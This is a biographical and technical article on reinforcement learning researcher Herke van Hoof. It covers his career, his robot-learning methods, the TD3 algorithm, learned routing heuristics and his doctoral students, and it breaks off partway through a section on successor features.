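# Herke van Hoof: career and research in reinforcement learning

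## Education, positions and the basics of reinforcement learning

Herke van Hoof is a Dutch machine learning researcher and an associate professor in the Amsterdam Machine Learning Lab (AMLab) at the University of Amsterdam. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He took a doctorate in robot learning at the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt in Germany, then held a postdoctoral fellowship at McGill University in Montreal. In Amsterdam he supervises doctoral students on a wider range of problems and takes part in the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, a Dutch research programme on AI that works with people. According to his University of Amsterdam page, his main interest is modular reinforcement learning, which splits a task into parts and reuses their solutions in other tasks.

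### Education and positions

Van Hoof studied artificial intelligence at the University of Groningen from 2005 to 2011. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in 2008 and a master's in 2011, both with honours. Both theses were about robot perception. His bachelor's thesis was about directing a robot's attention, and his master's thesis combined a face detector with a system that learns to track what it sees. On his Darmstadt profile page, *Herke van Hoof*, he says the aim was to have different perception systems train each other so that the robot keeps improving. His supervisors for this work included Tijn van der Zant, Marco Wiering and Peter Ford Dominey. He did part of it in Lyon, during a 2010 internship at the Robot Cognition Laboratory of INSERM, the French institute for medical research.

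He also competed in RoboCup, an international robotics contest. From 2008 to 2010 he led "the little green BATS", a student team in a soccer league for simulated NAOs, which are small humanoid robots. In Lyon he joined a team that entered a real NAO in RoboCup@Home, which tests household robots in realistic rooms. In 2010 and 2011 he belonged to another @Home team, BORG. His doctoral thesis also starts with the household robot.

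In 2011 he moved to TU Darmstadt, where he joined Jan Peters's Intelligent Autonomous Systems group, which develops methods for robots to learn motor skills. In 2015 he spent time at TU Munich, working with Patrick van der Smagt and others on robots that handle objects by touch. He submitted his thesis, *Machine Learning through Exploration for Perception-Driven Robotics*, on 20 September 2016 and took the oral examination on 1 November. Peters and an external expert, Marc Toussaint, were the referees, and the university awarded the doctorate with distinction.

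Van Hoof probably began his McGill fellowship in the last weeks of 2016, since he dates it from that year and says he moved after graduating. He worked there with professors Joelle Pineau, Gregory Dudek and David Meger. Pineau's group, the Reasoning and Learning Lab, studies how machines plan and learn under uncertainty. Dudek and Meger belong to the Mobile Robotics Lab, which works on robots that sense and navigate their surroundings in places such as open water. Van Hoof says the fellowship aimed to let robots learn new tasks more efficiently by drawing on prior knowledge and on experience with similar tasks.

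Van Hoof's profiles do not give the date of his move to the University of Amsterdam, but a start in the second half of 2017 or early in 2018 fits the other evidence. He was still lecturing at McGill in 2017. That summer, Amsterdam's Informatics Institute was recruiting in his field. AcademicTransfer's *Assistant professor Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a job advertisement that mentions AMLab, closed on 30 June 2017, but it does not name a candidate and is only weak evidence. A paper he wrote with Wouter Kool and Max Welling, both of Amsterdam, was in circulation by March 2018 and is listed on his University of Amsterdam staff profile. The first firm date is 25 March 2019, when he gave a talk at a Max Planck institute, *Modularity and transfer in reinforcement learning*, and the announcement described him as an assistant professor in Amsterdam.

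The post was tenure-track, meaning it leads to a permanent position if the university is satisfied after some years. The Darmstadt profile and others still list him as an assistant professor. So does ELLIIT's *Herke van Hoof*, an undated biography from a Swedish research network. It cites two lines of research that he first published on in 2020 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be much older than 2022. He is now an associate professor, the title given on his own Amsterdam page, which carries news from as late as August 2026. He was most likely promoted in the 2020s, but the exact year is unclear.

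### How reinforcement learning works

In Darmstadt, Van Hoof worked on handling objects inside a robot hand, as a 2015 paper in the University of Amsterdam's *Publications* list shows. An example of such a task is rolling a short rod across the fingertips of a two-fingered hand without dropping it. A much simplified version of this problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

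No engineer has programmed the movement. The hand has a description of its present situation, the *state* s, which might include the angles of its finger joints and the pressure on each fingertip. Ten times a second it sends its motors a command, the *action* a, and then receives a number, the *reward* r. The reward might be 1 when the rod reaches the far side and 0 at every other moment. This is the only information the hand gets about the goal. A human teacher could point out that the left finger pressed too hard, but a reward of 0 carries no such information.

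The *policy*, π, is the rule by which the hand chooses its actions. It either assigns one action to each state, a = π(s), or gives probabilities, π(a|s), from which the hand draws an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward. A common method in robot learning is *policy search*, in which the policy is a formula with adjustable parameters, and the algorithm changes those parameters directly and keeps the changes that increase the reward.

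An agent usually tries to maximize the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1. The sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. In his thesis, Van Hoof also interprets γ as the probability that an attempt continues at each step. With γ = 0.9, an attempt would last ten steps on average, and a distant reward counts for less because the attempt may end before it arrives.

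The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the hand can push the rod slowly or quickly, and earns a reward of 1 for bringing it across. A single quick push succeeds six times in ten. Otherwise the rod drops, which earns nothing and ends the attempt, so the quick push is worth 0.6 on average. Two slow pushes always succeed, but the reward comes one step later, so they are worth γ. The hand should therefore push slowly if γ is 0.9 and quickly if γ is 0.5.

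These worths are what a *value function* estimates: the total future reward, discounted in this way, to expect from a state, V(s), or from taking a particular action in a state, Q(s, a). Values always belong to a policy, since what the hand can expect depends on what it will do next. They also obey a useful rule. The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows,

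V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the following state and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Because of this rule an algorithm can learn something from every single step, without waiting for the attempt to finish.

An *actor-critic method* uses the rule to train a policy, called the actor, with the help of a learned value function, called the critic. After each step the algorithm computes the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive when the step turned out better than the critic's estimate. For example, the critic might value the starting position at 0.5 and the halfway position at 1. If the hand pushes slowly and arrives halfway without receiving a reward, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the algorithm raises its estimate for the starting position and makes a slow push more likely there. If the critic's estimate for the halfway position is too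 high, the algorithm will reinforce actions that lead to a bad position. The best-known paper from van Hoof's time with the McGill group is about errors of this kind.

This works only if the hand sometimes tries actions other than the one that currently looks best. If it found the quick push first and never tried anything else, it would keep dropping the rod. Van Hoof's thesis describes the standard remedies. An algorithm can pick a random action in a small fraction of steps, choose each action with a probability that grows with its estimated value, or add random variation around the action that looks best. He notes that usually only the last is practical for robots. A finger can move at any speed in a continuous range, so there is no list of actions to choose from.

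The last term is the *option*, a reusable sub-behaviour with its own policy, a stopping rule and, in the standard definition, a set of states in which it may start. "Regrasp the rod" could be an option that starts when the rod nears the edge of a fingertip and stops when both fingers hold it firmly again. If regrasping takes two seconds, the robot makes one decision instead of twenty. An option that works for a rod may also work for a pen, so the robot might not have to learn regrasping again. Van Hoof has published on options at Darmstadt, McGill and Amsterdam, and they are the clearest example of what he now calls modular structure.

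### Why data are scarce on a robot

*Data efficiency* is how little experience an algorithm needs to learn a task. It matters less for a computer game, since a program can play against itself day and night, but a robot has to work in real time. If one attempt at rolling the rod takes ten seconds, and a person needs another twenty to pick the rod up and put it back, a thousand attempts take more than eight hours, and a million take about 347 days without a break.

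Exploration can also damage a robot. The simplest way to explore is to add fresh random variation to the command at every time step, which makes a real arm or hand move jerkily. Van Hoof points out in his thesis that this motion wears the machine down, and that the robot often learns little from it because rapid variations in opposite directions cancel out before they have moved anything. A robot near people, or one holding something breakable, also cannot safely try every action.

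Data also become less useful as the robot's behaviour changes. Once the hand has switched from quick pushes to slow ones, its records of quick pushes describe situations it seldom meets. Some algorithms store old experience and learn from it again, which helps, but van Hoof noted in the 2019 talk that reinforcement learning typically needs "fresh" data at regular intervals. As a consequence, he said, most of the field's recent successes had come in games such as Atari and Go, where simulation supplies data in bulk. A simulator of the robot hand would also ease the shortage, but it would have to model friction and contact accurately, and a policy that exploits an error in the simulator will fail on the real hand.

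Sensors add to the demand. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers, most of which have nothing to do with the rod, and the algorithm must learn from experience which ones matter. Most reinforcement learning methods also assume that the state is fully visible, but a touch sensor gives only partial, noisy information about where the rod is.

At the end of his thesis, van Hoof wrote that his methods had succeeded on systems with few moving parts, but that robots in homes or hospitals "would still require an infeasible amount of data". He proposed building in what engineers already know, which could range from a full model of the robot's mechanics to just the fact that Newton's laws apply. He also suggested breaking long tasks into options, and finding a way to learn those options without a human having to define them. Finally, he wanted robots to explore by trying one approach for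 a while before switching to another.

The first two of these proposals have shaped his descriptions of his work ever since, but his explanation for the shortage of data has changed. In Darmstadt and Montreal, the difficulty lay with the robot, on which every attempt takes time and causes wear. In the statement on his University of Amsterdam page, he does not mention robots and attributes the problem to reinforcement learning itself, a "very general framework" whose generality tends to make its algorithms "extremely data-hungry". An algorithm with no built-in assumptions about its task must learn everything about it from experience. For instance, rolling a rod to the left is the mirror image of rolling it to the right, but a fully general method has to learn the two separately. On this account, the shortage would remain even if attempts were quick and caused no wear, and a remedy that works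 for a robot hand should also work for problems that involve no physical machine.

An earlier biography, published by ELLIIT, describes his interest as reinforcement learning "with structured data and prior knowledge". Its examples are combinatorial optimisation (finding the best among a vast number of arrangements, such as delivery routes), knowledge in symbolic form, and equivariant methods, which build symmetries like the one between left and right into the algorithm. The current statement replaces these examples with modular and hierarchical structure. Besides prior knowledge, it includes reusing what an algorithm has learned on one task to make learning the next more efficient.

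## Robot learning in Darmstadt and reinforcement learning at McGill

In his 2016 thesis, van Hoof asks how a robot can learn from its own exploration in places its designers never saw. Homes differ in their layout and objects, so engineers cannot program every necessary skill in advance. Demonstrating each task or labeling what the camera sees takes up the owner's time. Van Hoof wanted the robot to collect the data itself, using sensors that produce many noisy readings, and to learn in a practical number of attempts. He also wanted to spare engineers the work of tuning the method for each new setting. The thesis first covers a robot whose only task is to find out what is in front of it, then robots that learn from a reward.

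### Pushing objects to tell them apart

Van Hoof developed the first part with Oliver Kroemer and Jan Peters between 2012 and 2014. Their problem was that a camera image of a cluttered table is ambiguous. Two patches of the same colour may belong to one box or two, and a printed line can look like the edge of an object. Pushing the objects helps because the parts of one object usually move together. Other researchers had already built robots that did this, but most of those robots chose their pushes at random or by rules of thumb.

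The Darmstadt robot was a seven-jointed arm carrying a depth camera, a force sensor and a rod. Its software divided the visible surfaces into overlapping parts with a radius of 6 cm. After each push, the robot viewed the table from three sides and recorded which parts had moved more than 3 cm. Parts moving together was evidence that they belonged to the same object, but not proof, since one object can push another and the tracking software makes mistakes. The program therefore used probabilities over all possible groupings of the parts into objects, with the number of objects also unknown. Because the number of groupings grows exponentially with the number of parts, the program estimated these probabilities from random samples.

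To choose a push a, the program computed how much the outcome o could be expected to change its beliefs about the grouping g:

I(a) = E[D(p(g | o, a) ‖ p(g))].

Here p(g) is the probability of a grouping before the push and p(g | o, a) is its probability afterwards. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two neighbouring parts being one object or two. If pushing the first part would move the second with probability 0.9 when they are one object and 0.2 when they are two, the push yields about 0.4 bits of information on average. A push whose outcome would be equally likely in both cases yields no information, so the robot should leave that object alone.

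Van Hoof tested the grouping method and the choice of pushes separately. In the first test, the robot made fifteen random pushes in each of fifteen scenes with four household objects. The grouping method scored 0.86 on average, where 1 means full agreement with a human about which parts belong together. A simpler rule, which joins two parts if they have moved together more often than apart, scored 0.80 on the same data. In the second test, two of five objects stayed out of reach for the first ten pushes. When they came within reach, the robot used the information criterion to aim its next pushes mainly at them, and it learned the new grouping faster than with random pushes. Many of the random pushes still went to the three familiar objects, which tended to lie closer to the robot. Van Hoof acknowledges that this setup favoured the criterion and that random pushing does fairly well when all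 objects are equally easy to reach.

### Policy search with limited information loss

A robot with a task can concentrate on actions that seem likely to bring a reward, and does not need to understand everything on the table. To keep the robot from ending its exploration too early, van Hoof developed a policy search method that limits how much its behaviour can change at each update. *Learning of Non-Parametric Control Policies with High-Dimensional State Features* (van Hoof, Peters and Neumann, 2015) introduced the method, and *Non-parametric Policy Search with Limited Information Loss* (van Hoof, Neumann and Peters, 2017) described it more fully.

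The method extends relative entropy policy search, which Peters and others published in 2010. In that version, an engineer had to choose *features*, numbers that summarize the state. The new version replaces them with a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two states are. The program estimates the value of a new state from its similarity to states in memory, so the value function can become more detailed as the program collects more data.

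Learning proceeds in rounds. In most of the experiments, the robot makes ten attempts with its current policy and the program keeps the latest thirty. Let q(s, a) be the distribution of states and actions in these data. The program looks for a new distribution p(s, a) that solves

maximize ∬ p(s, a) r(s, a) ds da, subject to D(p ‖ q) ≤ ε.

The objective is the average reward, and the constraint keeps the new behaviour within a divergence ε of the old. The probabilities must also add up to 1, and the policy must lead to the states in p, given the physics of the robot. Without this last condition, the optimization could assign all the probability to states in which the task is already complete.

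The solution reweights the old data exponentially:

p(s, a) ∝ q(s, a) exp(δ(s, a)/η), with δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The quantity δ is close to the difference that an actor-critic method computes after each step, and is positive when an action turned out better than expected. Discounting enters through a small chance that the attempt restarts at each step. The number η, often called a temperature, determines how strongly the program favours the best actions. The program finds V and η by minimizing

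g(η, V) = ηε + η log[(1/n) Σ exp(δᵢ/η)]

over the n steps in memory. Each step then receives the weight wᵢ = exp(δᵢ/η), and a weighted regression fits a new policy that follows the heavily weighted actions most closely. The policy also includes random variation, which stays large in regions with little data, so the robot keeps exploring there.

For example, suppose the robot has tried three actions equally often in the same state, with δ equal to 1, 0 and −1. At a temperature of 0.2, the best action would receive 99% of the weight, and the divergence from the old behaviour would be about 1.06. A bound of 0.5 on the divergence raises the temperature to about 0.64, and the actions then receive 80%, 17% and 4% of the weight. The robot will still try the second action often enough to find out if the best one merely had a lucky result.

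This keeps learning stable because the estimates are reliable only near the data. After only a few attempts, a good state may look bad because the robot has tried only bad actions there. A method that always takes the highest estimate will then avoid that state and never correct the mistake. The bound applies to states as well as actions because a small change in the policy can have large consequences. If a finger moves slightly faster, the robot might drop the rod and end up in situations that the data do not cover.

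The user still has to choose ε, and Van Hoof and colleagues compared three values on a simulated pendulum. Its motor was too weak to lift it in one movement and had to swing it back and forth. With ε = 5, the reward rose quickly at first, but learning was erratic and the final result was worse. With ε = 0.05, learning was stable but slow. The middle value, 0.5, worked well on every simulated task they tried. The method also becomes slow to compute beyond about 5,000 steps of data. An approximation with 500 random features roughly halved the computing time for the pendulum, with almost no loss of performance.

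### Learning from touch and from a camera

The rod example in the previous section resembles a real experiment. In *Learning Robot In-Hand Manipulation with Tactile Features* (2015), van Hoof, Tucker Hermans (then also at TU Darmstadt), Neumann and Peters taught a ReFlex robot hand to roll a cylinder between two fingers while it slid along a surface. Each finger had two segments but only one tendon, and no sensor measured the joint between the segments. Such a hand is hard to model accurately, which was a reason to let it learn by trial and error.

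The state consisted of six numbers: a pressure reading and two estimates of finger position on each side. The robot chose a speed for each finger ten times a second. It lost reward for pressing too hard or too softly, for being far from the goal position and for large movements. The researchers started the robot with a rough hand-written policy, with a lot of random variation added.

Van Hoof and his co-authors ran only four independent trials, each with ten rounds of ten attempts. Each round involved about 50 seconds of movement, so a trial used a little over eight minutes of robot data, not counting the time between attempts. On average, the final policies earned more reward than a feedback controller the researchers had tuned by hand, but they were less consistent because the learned movement was fast and the fingers sometimes slipped off. The robot had trained on two wooden cylinders.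 It did almost as well on three of four new objects, but much worse on the fourth, a small, smooth vitamin container. The researchers believed that this was probably the first use of reinforcement learning for in-hand manipulation.

In the 2017 paper, van Hoof and colleagues attached an 80 cm rod to a robot arm and had the arm learn to swing it upright using only camera images and the last torque applied. They shrank each image to 15 by 20 pixels and added the change since the previous image. The method's input totaled 601 numbers, compared with six when it used touch. Five of six trials produced a policy that could swing the rod up and balance it, although the rod wobbled near the top and sometimes fell. The robot learned better when it received the joint angles directly. The researchers also had to set some of the kernel's parameters by hand because their automatic procedure did not always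 work. The experiment met the thesis's aim of learning from raw sensor data better than its aim of saving engineers' time.

On the arm, van Hoof had to protect the gears from jerky exploration, so the policy controlled gradual changes in torque. In the last part of the thesis, he looked for a general alternative to fresh random variation at every step. A robot can instead change the policy once and keep that change for a whole attempt, but then each attempt tests only one change. Van Hoof made the variation at each step depend on the variation before it, so that a change lasts for a while before another replaces it. In simulated control tasks, including a pendulum with delayed controls, an intermediate setting often earned more reward than either extreme. It also covered more of the possible states with less jerk than fresh variation at every step. He published this work with Daniel Tanneberg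 and Peters in 2017.

### TD3 and the overestimating critic

The 2017 paper also compared the Darmstadt method with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an actor-critic method that uses neural networks for both the policy and the critic. In a simulated navigation task with 400-pixel images, DDPG learned about as fast, but its results varied more and tended to be slightly worse at the end. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), by Scott Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, traced one weakness of DDPG to its critic and proposed a successor, TD3. Fujimoto and Meger were at McGill, but van Hoof had moved to Amsterdam by then.

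Ordinary estimation errors cause the problem. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The estimates are right on average, but the higher of the two is 6 in three cases out of four, so its average is 5.5. An algorithm that always relies on the highest estimate will therefore overestimate the value of its actions.

DDPG does not compare a list of actions. Its policy gives one action for each state, and training shifts that action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this can have the same effect. They compared two small updates to a policy, update A following the critic's estimates and update B following the true values, which the algorithm does not know. By the critic's estimates, A is at least as good as B, and by the true values, B is at least as good as A. If the critic does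 not undervalue B on average, then

estimate of A ≥ estimate of B ≥ true value of B ≥ true value of A.

The algorithm adopts A, so its critic tends to overestimate the value of the policy it is using. The errors also accumulate because the critic learns each value from its own estimate of the next one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step can add up to 10. In two simulated tasks, walking and hopping, the researchers found that DDPG's estimates clearly exceeded the rewards its policy later collected.

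TD3, short for *twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient*, makes three changes. The first is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. Both critics learn towards the same target,

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, ã), Q₂(s′, ã)),

where ã is the next action and the two estimates come from slowly changing copies of the critics, called *target networks*. If the reward is 1, the discount factor 0.99 and the estimates 10 and 8, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92. Using the higher estimate would give 10.90. If the true value were 9, the correct target would be 9.91, so the lower estimate can also be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues considered this the safer error. The policy is drawn towards actions that the critic overrates, and further training then spreads the mistake, whereas it tends to avoid actions that the critic underrates.

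The second change is to update the policy less often, once for every two updates of the critics. In a test on the hopping task, the critics' estimates settled when the policy was fixed, however fast the target networks changed. When the policy was also learning, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge. A poor critic leads to a poor policy, which makes the critic worse, so TD3 gives the critics time to reduce their errors before each policy update.

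The third change adds a little random noise to the next action ã when computing the target. A critic may have a narrow peak, where it assigns a high value to one exact action and low values to almost identical ones. Such a peak is more likely to be an error than a real opportunity. With the noise, the critic learns an average over similar actions, which flattens the peak.

The researchers tested TD3 on seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps each. It had the highest score on five, tied on one and was slightly behind the original DDPG on the last. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 4,372, and the best of the 2018 competitors scored 1,822. They also removed each change in turn. These are the average scores at the end of training on four of the tasks:

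| Task | Original DDPG | Retuned DDPG | TD3 | TD3 without lower-of-two | TD3 without delay | TD3 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,163 | 8,401 | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,591 | 8,988 |
| Hopper | 1,732 | 1,062 | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,407 | 2,393 |
| Walker2d | 1,521 | 2,362 | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,696 | 4,034 |
| Ant | 816 | 564 | 4,185 | 850 | 3,754 | 4,155 |

Using the lower of two critics' estimates mattered most. Without it, the score on Ant fell by about 80%, to near DDPG's level. HalfCheetah was an exception, since most of the improvement there came from better settings for DDPG, and TD3 did slightly better without the second critic's correction. The benefit of the other two changes also varied by task and was clearest on Hopper.

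TD3 has since appeared in particle accelerator research. *Application of Stochastic Control Algorithms for the Improvement of the Electron Injection* (2024) describes it as an extension of DDPG. The paper studies how to inject electrons more efficiently into BESSY II, an accelerator in Berlin that produces X-rays for research.

### Learning options by inference

Van Hoof's other main McGill paper, *An Inference-Based Policy Gradient Method for Learning Options*, was written with Matthew Smith and Joelle Pineau and appeared at the same 2018 conference as TD3. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) had already shown how an agent can learn the policies and stopping rules of its options from reward, without a person defining them. The 2018 paper changed how experience counts towards each option. According to *DAC* (2019), a paper on the same problem, it treated the active option as a hidden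 variable and averaged over all the options that could have been active at each step. If a finger movement would have been just as likely under "roll" as under "regrasp", both options can learn from it. In some earlier methods, only the option that was running would have learned, so each option had less data. A drawback is that if the agent updates its policy during an attempt instead of afterwards, the updates become more biased as the attempt gets longer. Van Hoof returned to the subject with David Kuric in *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022), which is about options that carry over to new tasks.

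## Students, collaborators and methods at the University of Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, van Hoof joined AMLab, a group with a much broader field than robotics. It works on reinforcement learning, generative models, causal inference and neural networks for graphs and geometric data. Jan-Willem van de Meent directs the group, and the other faculty members are Max Welling, van Hoof, Erik Bekkers, Christian Naesseth and Sara Magliacane. AMLab also runs joint labs with Qualcomm and Bosch. Van Hoof's own research broadened too, and his University of Amsterdam publication list includes papers on air traffic control, MRI scans, recommender systems and the timing of reminders in an exercise app.

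Welling was his most frequent senior co-author in the early Amsterdam years. They published about a dozen papers together between 2019 and 2023, nearly all with Wouter Kool, Wenling Shang, Elise van der Pol or Tim Bakker as first author.

Van Hoof also teaches the master's course in reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he announced on his University of Amsterdam news page that a European workshop had accepted papers by two master's students, Eduardo Terres Caballero and Oscar Miró López Feliu. He has co-organised a two-day course for doctoral students through the Dutch research school SIKS, on reinforcement learning for systems that assist people.

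### Doctoral theses and group members

His University of Amsterdam profile lists six doctoral theses without specifying his role in them. In the Dutch system, a *promotor* is formally responsible for a doctorate, and a *co-promotor* often does much of the daily supervision. Kool's entry in the university's register of graduates, *W.W.M. Kool, 1991*, lists Welling as supervisor (promotor) and van Hoof and Joaquim Gromicho as assistant supervisors (co-promotors).

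Kool's thesis, *Learning and optimization in combinatorial spaces* (2022), applies machine learning to vehicle routing. Shang's thesis, *Crafting deep learning models for reinforcement learning and computer vision applications* (2021), is about building assumptions about a task into a neural network. The number of papers each of the other four students wrote with van Hoof gives some idea of how closely they worked with him.

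| Year | Author | Thesis | Joint papers | Role of van Hoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wenling Shang | *Crafting deep learning models for reinforcement learning and computer vision applications* | 1 | Not stated |
| 2022 | Wouter Kool | *Learning and optimization in combinatorial spaces* | 6 | Co-promotor |
| 2022 | Qi Wang | *Functional representation learning for uncertainty quantification and fast skill transfer* | 4 | Not stated |
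| 2023 | Emiel Hoogeboom | *Normalizing flows and diffusion models for discrete and geometric data* | 0 | Not stated |
| 2024 | Jan Wöhlke | *Reinforcement learning and planning for autonomous agent navigation* | 4 | Not stated |
| 2026 | Niklas Höpner | *Algorithms for knowledge-guided sequential decision-making* | 3 | Co-supervisor |

Wang wrote three of the four papers with van Hoof alone, and Wöhlke wrote all four with van Hoof and Felix Schmitt, so van Hoof very likely supervised both. The lack of joint papers suggests that van Hoof had a small or mainly formal role in Hoogeboom's thesis, which is about generative models.

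Van Hoof's University of Amsterdam team page lists Höpner as a student co-supervised by Ilaria Tiddi. It also lists a postdoc, Sebastiaan de Peuter, and the doctoral students Adi Watzman, Marius Captari, David Kuric and Matthew Macfarlane, the last co-supervised by Diederik Roijers. At VU Amsterdam, van Hoof and Annette ten Teije supervise another postdoc, Floris den Hengst. The team page must predate Höpner's 2026 thesis, so others on it may have left as well. Watzman names van Hoof as supervisor in an AMLab profile with a 2026 copyright date. Watzman and den Hengst had a joint workshop paper accepted in July 2026.

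### Building a route stop by stop

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. With twenty stops, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Exact solvers find the shortest by ruling out large groups of routes at once, while heuristics find a good route in less time. People design most heuristics by hand, and a new condition, such as a limit on what a van can carry, may require a new one. In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) trained a neural network to serve as a heuristic instead of designing one by hand. ORTEC, a planning software company, funded the work.

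In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the map with the route so far, an action is the choice of the next stop, and a shorter route means a higher reward. The network first turns each stop's two coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. It then updates these vectors in three rounds of *attention*, each of which combines every stop's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the others. Afterwards, a stop's vector can reflect its surroundings, such as whether the stop is in a cluster or alone at the edge of the map.

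The network then chooses one stop at a time. It combines the average of all the vectors with those of the current stop and the starting stop. After another round of attention this gives a query q, which the network compares with a key kⱼ for each stop j:

uⱼ = 10 tanh(q·kⱼ/√d).

Here d is the length of the vectors. Stops already on the route get a score of −∞, and the probability of going to stop j next is exp(uⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(uᵢ) over all stops. If three stops remain, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The network can take the most probable stop every time, which gives the *greedy* route, or use these probabilities to draw many routes at random and keep the shortest.

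This design uses two facts about the problem. The order in which someone lists the stops does not affect the best route, so the network does not use it. The remaining task at any point is to find the shortest path from the current stop through the unvisited ones and back to the start, so the other stops already visited do not matter.

### Training against the greedy route

Kool and colleagues did not show the network any examples of good routes. For each random map s, the network drew a route π of length L(π), and the algorithm changed the network's parameters in the direction opposite to

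(L(π) − b(s)) ∇ log p(π | s),

where ∇ log p(π | s) is the direction that makes the route more probable. The *baseline* b(s) is there because length alone is a poor guide. A route of length 6 may be excellent on a map with scattered stops and bad on a compact one.

For b(s), Kool and colleagues used the length of the route that the best version of the network so far found by solving the same map greedily, rather than a critic's estimate as in an actor-critic method. If the greedy route has length 6.0 and the random one 5.8, the difference is −0.2 and the choices behind the random route become more likely; if the random route has length 6.3, they become less likely. The version of the network that produces the greedy routes stays fixed for 2,500 batches of maps, and a newer version replaces it only if the newer one does significantly better on 10,000 separate maps. The extra routes added about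 25% to the computing time. In a test with 20 stops, this baseline led to better routes than a critic did, both for the new network and for an older design.

The researchers trained each network for the travelling salesman problem on 128 million randomly generated maps. Training took about 46 hours on two graphics processors for the 100-stop version. They then tested the networks on 10,000 new maps of each size. The table shows how far, on average, the routes exceeded the optimal length.

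| Method | 20 stops | 50 stops | 100 stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest unvisited stop | 17.23% | 22.94% | 24.73% |
| Farthest insertion, a stronger hand-designed rule | 2.36% | 5.53% | 7.59% |
| A 2016 network trained with a critic, greedy | 1.42% | 4.46% | 6.90% |
| Attention network, greedy | 0.34% | 1.76% | 4.53% |
| Attention network, best of 1,280 routes | 0.08% | 0.52% | 2.26% |

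These were large improvements for a learned method, but the specialised solver Concorde already made the network unnecessary for this particular problem in 2018. Concorde found the optimal routes for all 10,000 maps with 100 stops in three minutes, while the network took about an hour in total to sample 1,280 routes per map. Kool and colleagues wanted a method that would carry over to problems without a good solver, not one that would beat Concorde, and they trained it with the same settings on several other routing problems. On one of these, delivery with limited vehicle capacity, the greedy routes for 100 customers were 7.34% longer than those of LKH3, a leading heuristic, but the whole test set took eight seconds instead of 13 hours. The programs ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

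The group later improved on these results. Deep policy dynamic programming, which Kool, van Hoof, Gromicho and Welling published in 2022, uses a learned network to guide a systematic search through partial routes. According to *Learning and optimization in combinatorial spaces*, it performs better and can handle conditions such as delivery times. The 2018 network has difficulty with these because it can exclude a stop that breaks a rule now but cannot easily detect that a permitted stop will cause a missed deadline later. Learned solvers in general still had this weakness when Tierney compared expectations with reality in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle Routing Problems*, a keynote at the LION 18 conference. By Tierney's account, they solved problems with "easy" side constraints and scaled "somewhat".

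### Avoiding repeats and using symmetry

Drawing routes at random is wasteful when the network is confident. If one route has a probability of 0.9, ten draws will produce it nine times on average, and the repeats add nothing because its length is always the same. Kool, van Hoof and Welling therefore worked out how to draw k different routes with the *Gumbel-top-k trick*. In principle, the algorithm gives every route π the score

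log p(π) − log(−log u),

with a fresh random number u between 0 and 1 for each route, and keeps the k highest. The result is the same as drawing routes one by one and setting each aside after it comes up. There are far too many routes to score individually, but those that begin with the same stops form a branch of a tree. The algorithm can draw the highest score in a branch directly from the branch's total probability, so at each step it needs to follow only the k best branches. The same method works for other things that a model builds piece by piece, such as sentences. Kool and his co-authors also used such samples to improve training.

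*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) builds symmetry into the policy. Van Hoof wrote it with van der Pol, Daniel Worrall, Frans Oliehoek and Welling. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for a problem made up of states, actions and rewards. Suppose a transformation g, such as a reflection, changes neither the rewards nor the way the system behaves. The network then guarantees that

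π(ga | gs) = π(a | s).

For the robot hand with its rod, the probability of pushing left in one position equals the probability of pushing right in the mirror-image position, so what the hand learns about one side immediately applies to the other. If the symmetry assumption is false, for example because one finger is weaker than the other, the constraint will lead the hand to learn the wrong behaviour. A 2022 paper extended the approach to several agents. Oliehoek lists van der Pol as a former member of his group who worked in Amsterdam with Welling, so van Hoof was probably a collaborator on this work rather than the main supervisor.

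### Combining sub-policies by planning

Symmetry helps within a single task, but the work closest to van Hoof's present interest in modular reinforcement learning is about reusing behaviour in new tasks, which was also the aim of his earlier research on options. In *Planning with a Learned Policy Basis to Optimally Solve Complex Tasks*, Kuric, Infante and colleagues (2024) showed how an agent can reuse behaviour in this way without any loss in performance. Infante and two of the other authors work at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona.

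One of their test environments is an office floor of 121 squares with two coffee machines, two mail points and two offices. A task might be to get coffee and mail in any order and then go to an office. The reward depends on more than the agent's position, since reaching an office counts only if the agent already has both items. The researchers therefore describe the task as a *finite state automaton*, a diagram of the stages of progress: nothing collected, coffee only, mail only, both, finished. An agent could treat each combination of progress and position as a state and learn in the usual way, but it would have to start learning again for every new diagram.

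The floor stays the same from task to task, so the agent can learn about it in advance. The six places where something can happen are called *exits*. For each sub-policy π, the agent learns six numbers, its *successor features*:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

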